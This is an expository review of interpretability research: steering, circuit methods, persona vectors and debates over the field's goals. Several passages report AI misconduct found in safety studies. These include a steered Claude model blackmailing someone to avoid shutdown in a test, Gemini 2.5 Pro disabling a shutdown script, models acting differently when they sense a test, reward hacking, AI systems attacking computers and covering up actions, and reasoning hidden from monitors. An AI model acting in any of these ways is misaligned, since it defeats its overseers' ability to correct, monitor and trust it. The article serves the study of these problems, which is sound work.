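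The advantage of the causal rankings depended on how the researchers steered the model. With a difference of averages, at least one of the three rankings beat the probes or the random choice in 94% of comparisons, but this fell to 44% when the researchers trained the steering vectors on examples. The probes did much better in one case, where the researchers tried to make Qwen-14B write verse by overwriting the heads' outputs with averages. Heads chosen by probes succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 20% for heads chosen by activation patching.

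On some models and tasks, steering all the heads at once gave equally good control. The flattery task was so easy that steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. Performance on this task fell to between 10% and 30% on prompts from another dataset. The original pairs asked for criticism of a haiku that the user said they loved or hated, so the vector may represent the user's opinion more than a general tendency to flatter. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect the choice of heads to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several properties at once, but they have not tested this.

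### Steering several layers together

The head ranking lists parts without the connections between them. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) try to use the connections as well. Their method takes autoencoder features at four or five layers and links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if both are active on the same text and their directions are similar. It keeps the 30 links most characteristic of texts showing the behaviour. At each layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the features on those links, and the same λ applies throughout.

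The researchers compared CircuitSteer with eight baselines, including a prompt, on four behaviours. They measured fluency as the perplexity of the steered text divided by that of the unsteered text. A method received a score only if this ratio stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 and the behaviour fell by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell below gives the reduction in the behaviour, with the perplexity ratio in brackets:

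| Model and behaviour | CircuitSteer | Prompt | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxic web text | 0.113 (1.32) | 0.053 (1.27) | 0.119 (1.12) |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxic comments | 0.072 (0.93) | – | 0.027 (1.04) |
| Gemma-2-2B, anger | 0.135 (0.86) | – | 0.230 (1.23) |
| Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy | 0.057 (1.04) | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic web text | 0.128 (0.51) | 0.110 (0.80) | 0.125 (0.34) |
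| Llama-3.1-8B, toxic comments | 0.034 (0.60) | 0.021 (0.53) | 0.077 (0.41) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 0.091 (0.79) | – | 0.147 (0.37) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 0.156 (1.37) | 0.202 (1.16) | 0.356 (1.03) |

CircuitSteer was the only method to receive a score in every row, although a rival achieved a larger reduction in five of the eight. Its consistency depends partly on where the researchers set the limits. They chose the perplexity range by having a judge model, and then people, inspect separate samples. A ratio of 0.01 means that perplexity has fallen a hundredfold, but a low ratio does not guarantee good writing, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

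CircuitSteer had modest side effects. On harmless prompts, it raised Gemma's median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, while steering a single layer with a difference of averages raised it to at least 41.8. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about three percentage points in both models, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by about two.

The evidence that the links matter is mixed. On sycophancy in Gemma, the full method worked and every simplified version failed, including one that ignored whether the directions were similar. In Llama, however, a version that steered a single layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method at the same λ (0.193 against 0.128) and did less damage to fluency. On toxic web text in Gemma, replacing the learned features with random directions achieved 0.062, close to the full method's 0.075, though random directions failed in the other three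 tests. Using plain difference vectors at the same layers as CircuitSteer badly damaged fluency, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain CircuitSteer's results.

CircuitSteer also gives weaker evidence of a causal circuit than patching does. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that being active together and pointing the same way only approximates a causal connection. Their experiments test the finished steering vectors, but not the individual links.

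### Predicting which feature will steer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a more direct test of the value of connections. It describes two features that are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network used to build attribution graphs. Both respond to text about green and directly promote words for green. But inhibiting the first left the answer at "Green", while inhibiting the second changed it to "Red".

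The difference came from what each feature connects to. The first feeds later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character strings that specify colours on web pages, while the second feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter if the question called for a code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited the first feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

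They then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike but of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group from descriptions, without seeing the steering results. The score for each ranking was

normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

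| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing at identifying the feature that steers. Using downstream connections improved the score from 0.457 to 0.381, which moves the correct feature up by only about a third of a place in a group of five. The test also covered only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Even so, it is evidence that the links between features contain useful information that a list of features lacks.

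The team has used the same idea in safety testing. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it. The team strengthened each feature in a test scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Of these features, only that one led the model to blackmail.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from a written description of a trait and automatically produces two contrasting groups of activations. The persona vector is the difference between their averages. Subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced, without retraining the model. Later researchers built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big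 Five personality dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once.

Developers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far a model's activations point along its persona vector. Monitoring works as long as the vector reveals the trait, even if steering with it wouldn't suppress the trait. Neither monitoring nor suppression requires finding a circuit, because developers can use the method without knowing which parts of the model produce or read the trait.

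### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known practical use of steering comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. One test gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good conduct might have depended on knowing that it was being tested.

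To find out, the researchers subtracted directions that seemed to represent this awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists 14 of these directions. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the last-token activations for two sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

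Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. With most of them, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at 0% or rose to between 1% and 5%, but with some it rose to as much as 8% or 9%. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

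The 8% figure therefore comes from the most effective directions on one test, and does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. On a second test, about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to a few per cent, and on a third, about financial crime, it stayed at zero. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand. They could not rule out that steering had impaired the model's reasoning, or that some of the directions mixed awareness of being tested with something closer to ethics. They concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

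The researchers chose the directions without using a circuit. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the best vector came from one pair of prompts, that autoencoder features did no better despite years of investment in them, and that the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. Their partial understanding was enough to show that the test result was unreliable. A tested account of how the model recognises a test and uses that information could help settle the questions the audit left open, above all whether the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested or altered something else.

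Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

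## What mechanistic interpretability should aim for

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a useful result from steering vectors whose workings nobody could explain in detail. Some researchers regard work like this as a stopgap until they understand models fully, while others think it is a better use of their time than pursuing full understanding.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in aim. Suppose that a model writes a security hole into code for monitoring AI systems, an example that Nanda uses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers could want any of three things:

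- A complete account would describe all of the model's mechanisms, including what led to this act and what else could trigger it.
- Partial understanding would answer a stated question about the case, such as whether the model was confused or acted deliberately.
- Control or monitoring would prevent or flag such code, for instance with a probe on the model's activations, whether or not anyone knew why the model wrote it.

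### The case for a complete account

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Because engineers do not design a model's mechanisms, they can't predict harmful behaviour from the design or rule it out. Testing from outside is especially weak at detecting deception, because a deceptive model may behave well in the test. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers also discover jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trying them. If they could see what a model knows and how a jailbreak works, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

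Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including weak safeguards and a tendency to lie. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. Such a scan could work without explaining the whole model, but Amodei describes the field's goal as a tool that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The field was still far from that goal. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

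In 2025 Amodei was very confident that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Leo Gao, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse models, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and points to circuits that are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful.

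Goodfire's evidence on neurons has since made some researchers more hopeful. If a network's own neurons are mostly readable, researchers can study the network directly, without first training a second one to untangle it. Cammarata expects AI agents to run the necessary experiments in large numbers, and now thinks the outlook is far better than it once seemed. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

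### Google DeepMind's turn to stated problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering. The team mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, to turn out well. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and thought that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents.

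The team now starts from a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help prepare for AGI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. Here, the proxy task could be to suppress a current model's awareness of being tested. A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to uncover it. In other cases, it is enough to make a prediction, for example that a small change to the prompt will stop a behaviour.

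The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, and gives its study of shutdown as an example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's activations, and they no longer believe that methods that examine activations are inherently more rigorous.

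### The negative results on autoencoders

Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason it changed its approach to interpretability. For much of 2024, the team judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. The team improved these scores but could not tell how useful the improvements were.

The scores could also make the method look better than it was. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers usually reported the increase in loss on a linear scale, which hides this, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The estimate relied on extrapolating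 from scaling curves, but at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind still saw no sign that the reconstruction error would disappear.

The team learned more when it tested autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this mostly proved wrong. Results on unlearning were similarly poor. One outside study found autoencoder features better for detecting personal information, but worse when the data were only in English. The team announced in March 2025 that it would give this research lower priority.

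Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. They revealed features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Strengthening these features could make a model invent an answer it did not have, or decline a question it could have answered. Nanda, who leads the team, concludes that autoencoders are good for suggesting hypotheses but work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change. The negative results therefore count against autoencoders as general-purpose tools for detection and control. They are weaker evidence that a complete account is impossible, since researchers might reach one by other means.

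Google DeepMind accepts that ambitious work may still succeed and describes it as one bet among several. But it wants to judge that work, like everything else, by whether it helps with a task.

### The case for control without a mechanism

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. They blame the field's founding assumption that researchers can reduce a huge network to mechanisms simple enough for people to follow. They favour a top-down approach, in which researchers directly read and change representations spread over many neurons. On this view, a developer who can detect and suppress dishonest answers does not need to identify the heads that produce them.

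The low specificity of many circuits gives this position some support, because a correct circuit may still be a poor place to intervene. Monitoring has also worked in practice. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Probes can detect this signal in real time, and a developer can use them without knowing what produces it. However, Goodfire is also behind the new optimism about complete accounts.

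Researchers could even have another model answer the questions. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an overseer on a large collection of experiments on a "subject model", then on oversight tasks whose answers people can verify. To determine whether the subject model has an objective it would not disclose, the overseer would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet it. This is a research plan, and its hardest requirement is giving people good reason to trust the overseer's answers.

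The charge that mechanistic work has produced no insight is too strong. Researchers used the induction circuit's mechanism to build a working one by hand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the related complaint that interpretability has not led to major innovations. One of its examples is the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models, language models that carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at it. These examples show that knowledge of mechanisms can be useful, but not that it is the best way to make a model safe. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept them and still prefer to put the effort elsewhere.

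### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. The team had concentrated on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact, with the long-term aim of understanding the models fully. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

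One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will miss more problems when they read the output, so they need monitors that inspect activations.

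The other pressure comes from incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation drove its decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has put considerable effort into answering them.

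The team is continuing some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. One tool for such work is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one set of numbers changes as another set changes, and the lens averages such tables over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy values, so an improved version released in October 2026 groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and learns a weight for each. In practice this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The new lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it does not trace the circuit that computes them.

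Lindsey's reasons are about what safety work needs now, and they would hold even if a full decomposition were possible. The announcement is therefore better evidence that safety work is urgent than that full decomposition has failed. It still matters for Amodei's forecast, because the team best placed to build a complete account is now spending more of its time on other work.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also differ in method. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 account, Lindsey's team explored an interesting behaviour freely and used objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind advises most researchers to limit their exploration time, by an amount that can vary with the project (its own target is two weeks), and then look for a task that validates their findings. It thinks Lindsey's team could safely be less strict because the team had good judgement and early access to new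 models.

### Whether partial accounts can rule out hidden behaviour

A method that covers only part of a model can show that the model has a hidden goal by finding it. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, since a hidden goal may lie in the part the method does not cover.

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose that a tool covers nine concepts in ten and detects a covered concept on nine occasions in ten, independently each time. The chance that it never detects a given concept in n uses is then

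P(missed) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

The chance that the tool misses a concept is 19% after one scan and about 11% after two. It never falls below 10%, because repeated scans cannot find a concept that the tool doesn't cover. Adding another technique can bring it below 10% only if that technique covers concepts the tool doesn't.

Recent audits show how much partial methods can find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. On a benchmark that uses a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents using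 the method did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects that the part that writes the descriptions can hallucinate the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which is a good answer when a description reports something suspicious, but if a description leaves out a hidden goal, the auditor has nothing to check.

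Supporters of a complete account are right that ruling out hidden behaviour requires explaining much more of a model. But nobody has a complete account of a large model, so nobody has yet shown that one could rule out hidden behaviour. Google DeepMind suspects that networks combine a readable structure, which accounts for the main drivers of behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Most progress so far has been on the readable structure. If Google DeepMind is right, even an excellent account of the main drivers could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

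### Whether understanding keeps up with larger models

Google DeepMind thinks several obstacles put near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach. Networks may spread one concept over several layers. When researchers remove one component, others compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error term, so the list of features keeps growing. Finally, a modern agent writes thousands of tokens, calls other programs and reads their output. Each token it samples affects everything that follows, so an explanation of one prediction covers only a small part of what the agent did.

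The strongest evidence on the other side is from Cammarata, who reports similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If this holds up, individual units do not become harder to read as models grow. But inneratom-ai found that larger models also use more units at once, and a list of readable neurons does not explain how they work together over a long task.

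Automation could close some of this gap, because better models can also do more of the research. Google DeepMind reports that agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations, and agents wrote the descriptions in Goodfire's study of neurons. Researchers could therefore plausibly label every neuron in a very large model. Explaining a long sequence of decisions is a different problem, and there is much less evidence of progress on it.

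### Whether present usefulness predicts later usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team assumes that methods which solve problems in today's models are a good guide to what will work in future ones. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five. It is wary of toy models and GPT-2 small because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. It also warns that proxies can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to phrases such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

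One reader replied to Google DeepMind's post that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Induction heads support this argument somewhat, since researchers first found them in toy models and the discovery later helped others design new architectures. But people remember the successes, so a few famous cases can't show how often open-ended work succeeds. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should do such work, but its members disagree about how much.

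Technical measures can be a poor guide to later usefulness, as the autoencoders' reconstruction scores were. Success on a real task can also fail to carry over to other models. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that the prompt that made Gemini 2.5 Pro comply with shutdown did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models. Reading the chain of thought solved the Gemini case in 2025, but a year later Lindsey cited less informative reasoning as a reason to develop other methods. Reading the chain of thought depends on models writing out informative reasoning, which training can change. Methods that read activations may last longer, but they too depend on how a model happens to represent things. Researchers could test whether success carries over by ranking methods on one generation of models and checking whether the ranking holds on the next.
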